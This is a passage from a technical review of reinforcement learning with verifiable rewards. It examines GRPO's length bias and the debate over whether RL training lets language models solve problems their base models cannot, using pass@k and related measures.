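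This supports the claim that GRPO can inflate length. The practitioner guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) still recommends Dr. GRPO when answers keep getting longer and accuracy doesn't improve. But Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the length division alone. The growth that remains under Dr. GRPO also needs another explanation, and more useful reasoning is an obvious candidate.

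### Does the bias explain R1-Zero's long answers?

Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-V3-Base with R1-Zero on the same 500 MATH questions. The average lengths below are in characters and exclude answers that hit the token limit. The growth factors are calculated from the researchers' figures.

| Answers | DeepSeek-V3-Base | R1-Zero | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0× |
| Incorrect | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9× |
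| Not in the required format | 881 | 7,870 | 8.9× |

Wrong answers were 1.67 times as long as right ones before training and 1.65 times as long afterward, so both grew by about the same factor. If the length bias were the main cause of the growth, wrong answers should have grown more, because the bias favors long wrong answers and short right ones.

This doesn't rule out the formula as a cause. Training that tolerates rambling in wrong answers could also lengthen right ones, because the model writes each answer before it is graded. The sets of right and wrong answers also cover different questions before and after training, because R1-Zero solves many that its base model failed. Still, an eightfold increase in the length of correct answers is hard to attribute to a formula that directly favors short ones. The bias probably contributed to the length of R1-Zero's answers without being the main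 reason for it.

In the same comparison, training corrected most of the base model's wrong answers. It's less clear that self-reflection was responsible. Liu and colleagues took the questions on which R1-Zero reflected at least once in eight tries, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the answers that contained reflection with those that didn't. For nearly half the questions, the answers with reflection were no more accurate.

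Reflection could still be useful despite that result. On an easy question, both groups may be right every time, which leaves no room for a difference. A model may also recheck mainly when an attempt is going badly, and those attempts would succeed less often even if the rechecking helped. A better test would continue the same half-finished answer with and without reflection and compare the results. Liu and colleagues also point out that reflection could help during training by leading the model to try more approaches, even where it doesn't make finished answers more accurate.

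### Later work on length

Some later findings support the view that answers grow because longer attempts work better. *Cliff* (2026) derives that GRPO lengthens answers only when the correct ones in a group are longer than the incorrect ones. The derivation adds up the advantages of all tokens without adjusting for length. The original GRPO formula divides each answer's sum by its length, so each answer contributes only its advantage, and these advantages sum to zero across the group. The derivation therefore describes Dr. GRPO better than the original formula, and it offers a reason for the growth that Liu saw under Dr. GRPO.

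The length division can also make answers shorter. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), a separate group at the Chinese company Meituan, describe the same bias but judge its effect under GRPO to be "not very significant", since the updates from right and wrong answers roughly balance. They found a larger effect in GSPO, a variant that clips whole answers instead of single tokens. In practice, GSPO's clipping discards more wrong answers than right ones, so the preference for short right answers dominates. When they undid the length division, Qwen2.5-7B's answers grew from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens on average, and its AIME 2024 score rose from 11.8% to 14.7%. A larger Qwen3 model's answers grew by a similar factor, and its score rose from 76.7% to 83.6%.

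*Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) describes the same problem in a model that lists the objects in an image. A good answer with about 500 objects can exceed 30,000 tokens, while one that stops early may be a tenth as long. Early in training, the short answers were more likely to have a positive advantage, and dividing by answer length gave their tokens about ten times the weight, so training pushed the model to find fewer objects. The paper used Dr. GRPO's constant divisor to fix this. GRPO therefore doesn't always make answers longer, because the direction of the bias depends on which answers dominate the updates.

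The drawback of not dividing by answer length, as in Dr. GRPO, is that a 1,000-token answer has ten times as many tokens affecting the update as a 100-token answer, all at full weight. In *Balanced Aggregation*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared a closely related method, which averages over all tokens in a group, with GRPO's method of averaging within each answer first. Wrong answers in their runs were longer than right ones, so averaging over all tokens gave the wrong ones too much influence. Across two models and two training sets, neither method was consistently better. Their peak scores differed by at most 1.4 points, but averaging over all tokens gave the lower final score in three of the four settings. This isn't a full test of Dr. GRPO, because both methods kept the division by the spread of rewards.

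In Liu's derivation, "unbiased" describes the gradient, and an update can be unbiased in that sense while still giving long answers more total influence. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, points to work by Ding and colleagues on whether an update can follow the correct gradient and stay neutral about length.

Schwab also shows that dividing by length can make a model fail more often, as well as change the style of its answers. In one example, the method samples one attempt per question and compares it with attempts at other questions. The model initially fails 10% of the time in 100 steps, succeeds 10% of the time in one step, and succeeds 80% of the time in 100 steps. The length-divided update favors the one-step success so strongly that it takes probability away from the long successes, and the overall failure rate rises. With these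 probabilities, this happens only if the other outcomes are more than about 33 times as long as the short success. In another of Schwab's simulations, the length-divided method did worse at first but later overtook the undivided one, even though its update is biased.

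## Whether RL solves problems the base model cannot

The missing reward signal that Liu and colleagues describe can stop training from starting, but it doesn't limit what a model can learn once training works. In April 2025, Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University made the stronger claim that current RLVR has such a limit. They argued that it makes a model more reliable on problems its base model could already solve in enough tries, but doesn't enable it to solve new ones.

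### How pass@k can reverse a ranking

Most of the evidence on both sides consists of pass@k scores at large k. To estimate pass@k, Yue and colleagues sample $n$ answers to each problem, count the correct ones, $c$, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong, and the average is over all problems. If 3 of 128 answers are right, the estimate for that problem is 2.3% at $k = 1$ and 88% at $k = 64$.

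Suppose a test has only two problems, and the models have these chances of success on each try:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 96% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is far better with one try. The base model is ahead from 21 tries on, because it has some chance of solving both problems.

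### The base models catch up

For math, Yue and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, along with versions that another project had trained with GRPO. They also tested models for code and for math problems with images. These models had some fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, so "base model" in their case means the model just before RLVR. Each base model and its RL-trained version got the same prompt, with no solved examples, and could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer. The temperature was 0.6, and each model typically got 128, 256 or 1,024 tries per problem.

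The trained models led at k = 1 on every math test, and the base models overtook them as k grew, usually when k was in the tens or hundreds. On Minerva Math, the 32B base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. The code and image results followed the same pattern.

One of the models tested was Liu's Oat-Zero-7B, the version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with Dr. GRPO. Yue and colleagues discuss it alongside DAPO-32B, which also scored well on AIME 2024. Both models started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on that test but ended up behind them. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had to use the same template as Oat-Zero-7B. Liu had found that this template lowered the base model's scores, so it might have caught up even sooner if given the question without a template.

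To see how coverage changes during training, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on those and on 821 others from the same collection:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, other problems | Pass@256, other problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
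| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

They highlight a rise in pass@1 from 26.1% to 42.5%, but that leaves out the first 150 steps. On the other problems, those steps raised pass@1 by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by only 0.8. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. Most of the narrowing therefore came late, after most of the gain in pass@1.

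Not every algorithm narrowed the model's coverage, either. Yue and colleagues compared six, and three of them matched the base model or beat it by at most 0.6 points at pass@256 on the other problems. The results are better evidence that RLVR failed to expand coverage than that it necessarily shrinks it.

A trained model usually gives less varied answers, which could by itself explain a lower score at large k. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as random as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but still fell below the base model's at large k.

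### Were the solutions already there?

Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a range of LiveCodeBench coding problems they list individually, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those.

They then measured how natural the trained model's answers looked to the base model, using *perplexity*:

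$$\text{PPL}=\left(p_1\,p_2\cdots p_T\right)^{-1/T}$$

Here $p_1,\dots,p_T$ are the probabilities that the base model assigns to the answer's $T$ tokens, each given the question and the preceding tokens. Perplexity is 1 if every token has probability 1, and it rises as those probabilities fall. The trained model's answers had perplexities similar to those of the base model's own most typical answers. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model already contained these reasoning paths.

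This test can't support such a broad conclusion. It covers only two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model to each problem. Perplexity also averages over tokens, which can hide a crucial step that the base model would almost never take. If one token in a 1,000-token solution has a probability of one in a million, it raises the perplexity of the whole solution by only about 1.4%.

The comparison with *distillation*, which means fine-tuning a model on solutions written by a stronger one, is more informative. DeepSeek had distilled DeepSeek-R1 into Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the resulting model scored well above the base model at every k tested. So the pass@k test can detect when training expands the set of problems a model can solve, and such an expansion is possible in a 7B model.

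Distillation has an unfair advantage, though, because it trains the model on complete solutions from a stronger model, while RLVR only marks the model's own answers right or wrong. DeepSeek-R1 was itself trained with reinforcement learning, so we also can't tell from the result where the new reasoning patterns first came from.

### Right answers from wrong reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. If base models benefit from lucky guesses more than trained models do, their lead at large k could be partly due to luck.

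Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read the successful answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, after removing problems that were easy to guess, they found sound solutions from the base model for 5 of 6 problems and from the trained model for 4 of 6. The code results are also less open to the objection, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

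These checks are small, and at least one looks too lenient. Yue and colleagues present a base-model solution to a hard AIME problem as an example of correct reasoning. The solution adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then uses 805 where the sum should be 905. The errors cancel, so it reaches the correct answer, 73. The final equation is right, so the answer isn't a blind guess, but a strict grader would reject the solution.

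Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. It counts a correct answer only if the chain of thought (CoT), the written reasoning before the answer, is also correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B and had an 8B model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, grade each solution several times.

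Ordinary pass@k showed the same crossover that Yue found. With the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to K = 1,024. The gap was especially large on AIME 2025, which was released after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC, and training brought no improvement on Minerva Math, which includes many physics problems.

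This is evidence against Yue's claim, since the base model apparently failed to find sound solutions that the trained model found. However, it comes from one pair of models and two 30-problem contests, and it depends on an 8B grader. The grader was distilled from a DeepSeek reasoning model, so it might be more likely to approve solutions in the reasoning style that reinforcement learning encourages. Wen and colleagues checked some of its decisions on the hardest problems by hand, and also tried accepting a solution only if every grading approved it.

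They also offer a proof that GRPO favors sound reasoning even though it rewards only the answer. Suppose a fraction $p_c$ of sampled solutions have sound reasoning, which leads to a right answer with probability $\alpha$, while unsound reasoning does so with probability $\beta$. In a large group whose rewards have standard deviation $\sigma$, the average advantage of a sound solution is

$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

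This is positive as long as $\alpha>\beta$ and some solutions are unsound. The result explains how training can improve reasoning without checking it. But the model has to sample sound solutions before the update can favor them, so the proof is compatible with Yue's view.

### Longer training

Another objection is that the runs Yue studied were too short or too narrow. Wen and colleagues describe two 2025 studies that support this objection. In *ProRL*, Mingjie Liu (not Zichen Liu) and colleagues reported new reasoning patterns after prolonged training, though they also acknowledged a loss in pass@k. They suspected that earlier experiments had stayed within one subject and stopped before real exploration could begin. The *AceReason-Nemotron* study reported pass@k gains up to k = 1,024, and its lasting lead on a newer version of LiveCodeBench is hard to reconcile with Yue's code results.

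More training steps alone don't seem to be enough, since pass@256 fell in Yue's own run. Chen, Zheng and colleagues saw the same decline when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH for *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026). Between the 5th and the 20th pass through the questions, average pass@1 on Minerva Math and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

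Their explanation is that most training goes to problems the model can already solve. If one of eight sampled answers is right, the success rate is probably around 1/8, and pass@256 is then practically 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can narrow the range of answers the model gives, which hurts performance on other problems.

An overall decline could therefore hide some real gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues followed the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during standard training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. Failing 256 times doesn't prove that the model can't solve a problem, though. A model with a 0.2% success rate has about a 60% chance of failing every time, and would then have a 40% chance of solving the problem in another 256 tries even if training changed nothing.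 Chen, Zheng and colleagues analyze this sampling noise, but their intervention is stronger evidence.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained the model only on problems for which all eight sampled answers were wrong, and its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. This also qualifies Liu's argument about the missing reward signal. They give each wrong answer a reward of −1 and, unlike GRPO, don't subtract the average reward, so the update makes all eight answers less likely. The model may then find the right answer because the wrong answers it used to give most often have become less likely, so it could still be drawing on solutions the base model had.

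Their full method puts most of the weight on such problems. On AIME 2025, it solved 19 of 30 problems within 256 tries, compared with 16 for the base model and 14 for GRPO. On the three other tests, it beat the base model by at most 0.4 points, so its main benefit there was avoiding GRPO's losses. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) presents another method for preventing those losses and states that the method doesn't discover kinds of solutions absent from the base model.

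Yue and colleagues suggest better exploration and training in which a model interacts with an environment over many turns. Liu has since worked in that direction, co-authoring *SPIRAL* (2025), on self-play in zero-sum games, and *GEM* (2025), on training agents. The phrase "incentivizes reasoning" in *SPIRAL*'s title could mean either that self-play elicits an ability the model already has or that it creates a new one.

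### A few solutions from a teacher

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, claim to go beyond the base model by combining reinforcement learning with a little distillation. They first give the model 256 tries at each training problem to find those at or just past its limit. A stronger model then writes solutions to 20 of these, and the student trains on them before training with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeat the cycle three times.

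Across five models and three tests, the curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The starting models failed to solve 538 problems in 256 tries. After training with the curriculum, the models could solve 226 of those but no longer solved 38 that they had solved before, leaving 350 unsolved.

This result isn't a counterexample to Yue's claim about RLVR alone, because the model was first trained on a teacher's solutions, and Yue had already found that distillation expands coverage. The new finding is how few solutions might be needed. But the main comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same solutions without the later reinforcement learning, so it's unclear how much each step contributed.

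Some of the starting scores also look implausibly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which Wen and colleagues used to grade competition math, scores 0.0% on AIME 2024 at pass@1 and 16.7% at pass@256. If the test set-up was lowering the models' scores, training may have partly taught them to work around it. Ordinary RLVR also raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, above the 33.3% that Cai and colleagues reached with their curriculum.

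### What "present in the base model" means in practice

A language model gives almost any sequence of words at least a tiny probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that, given an astronomically large number of tries (k), even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. Whether a solution counts as present in the model therefore depends on the number of tries allowed, and they defend their limits of 128 to 1,024 as practical.

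Repeated tries are practical for a researcher with an answer key. A base model with a 2% success rate needs 50 tries on average to produce a right answer, and someone then has to recognize it. Software tests or a proof checker can do that for some tasks. Without a checker, a user gets answers that are nearly all wrong, and the most common one is usually wrong too. For that user, a model that goes from 2% to 90% has gained an ability, even if Yue is right about where it came from. By late 2026, AI systems had proved major open conjectures, as Scott Aaronson recounts in "The Mathocalypse" (October 2026), but those proofs don't by themselves show what pretraining and reinforcement learning each contributed.

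Studies of what changes inside the models haven't settled whether RL lets them solve problems the base model can't. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features whose link to reasoning was undetectable early in training and clear by the end, and treats them as reasoning behaviors that RLVR built from scratch. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes the model's output probabilities rather than how it represents arithmetic errors. Both could be right, since a model can develop new features without changing how it represents arithmetic errors.

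Sometimes a base model can reason if its answer starts with a suitable opening, without hundreds of samples or an answer key. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compares trained models with base models whose answers begin with a short cue. For Qwen3-14B, reinforcement learning added little accuracy beyond what the cue provided. On MATH-500, the trained and base models differed most in the first few tokens of an answer, where training had made the cue more likely, and much less after that.
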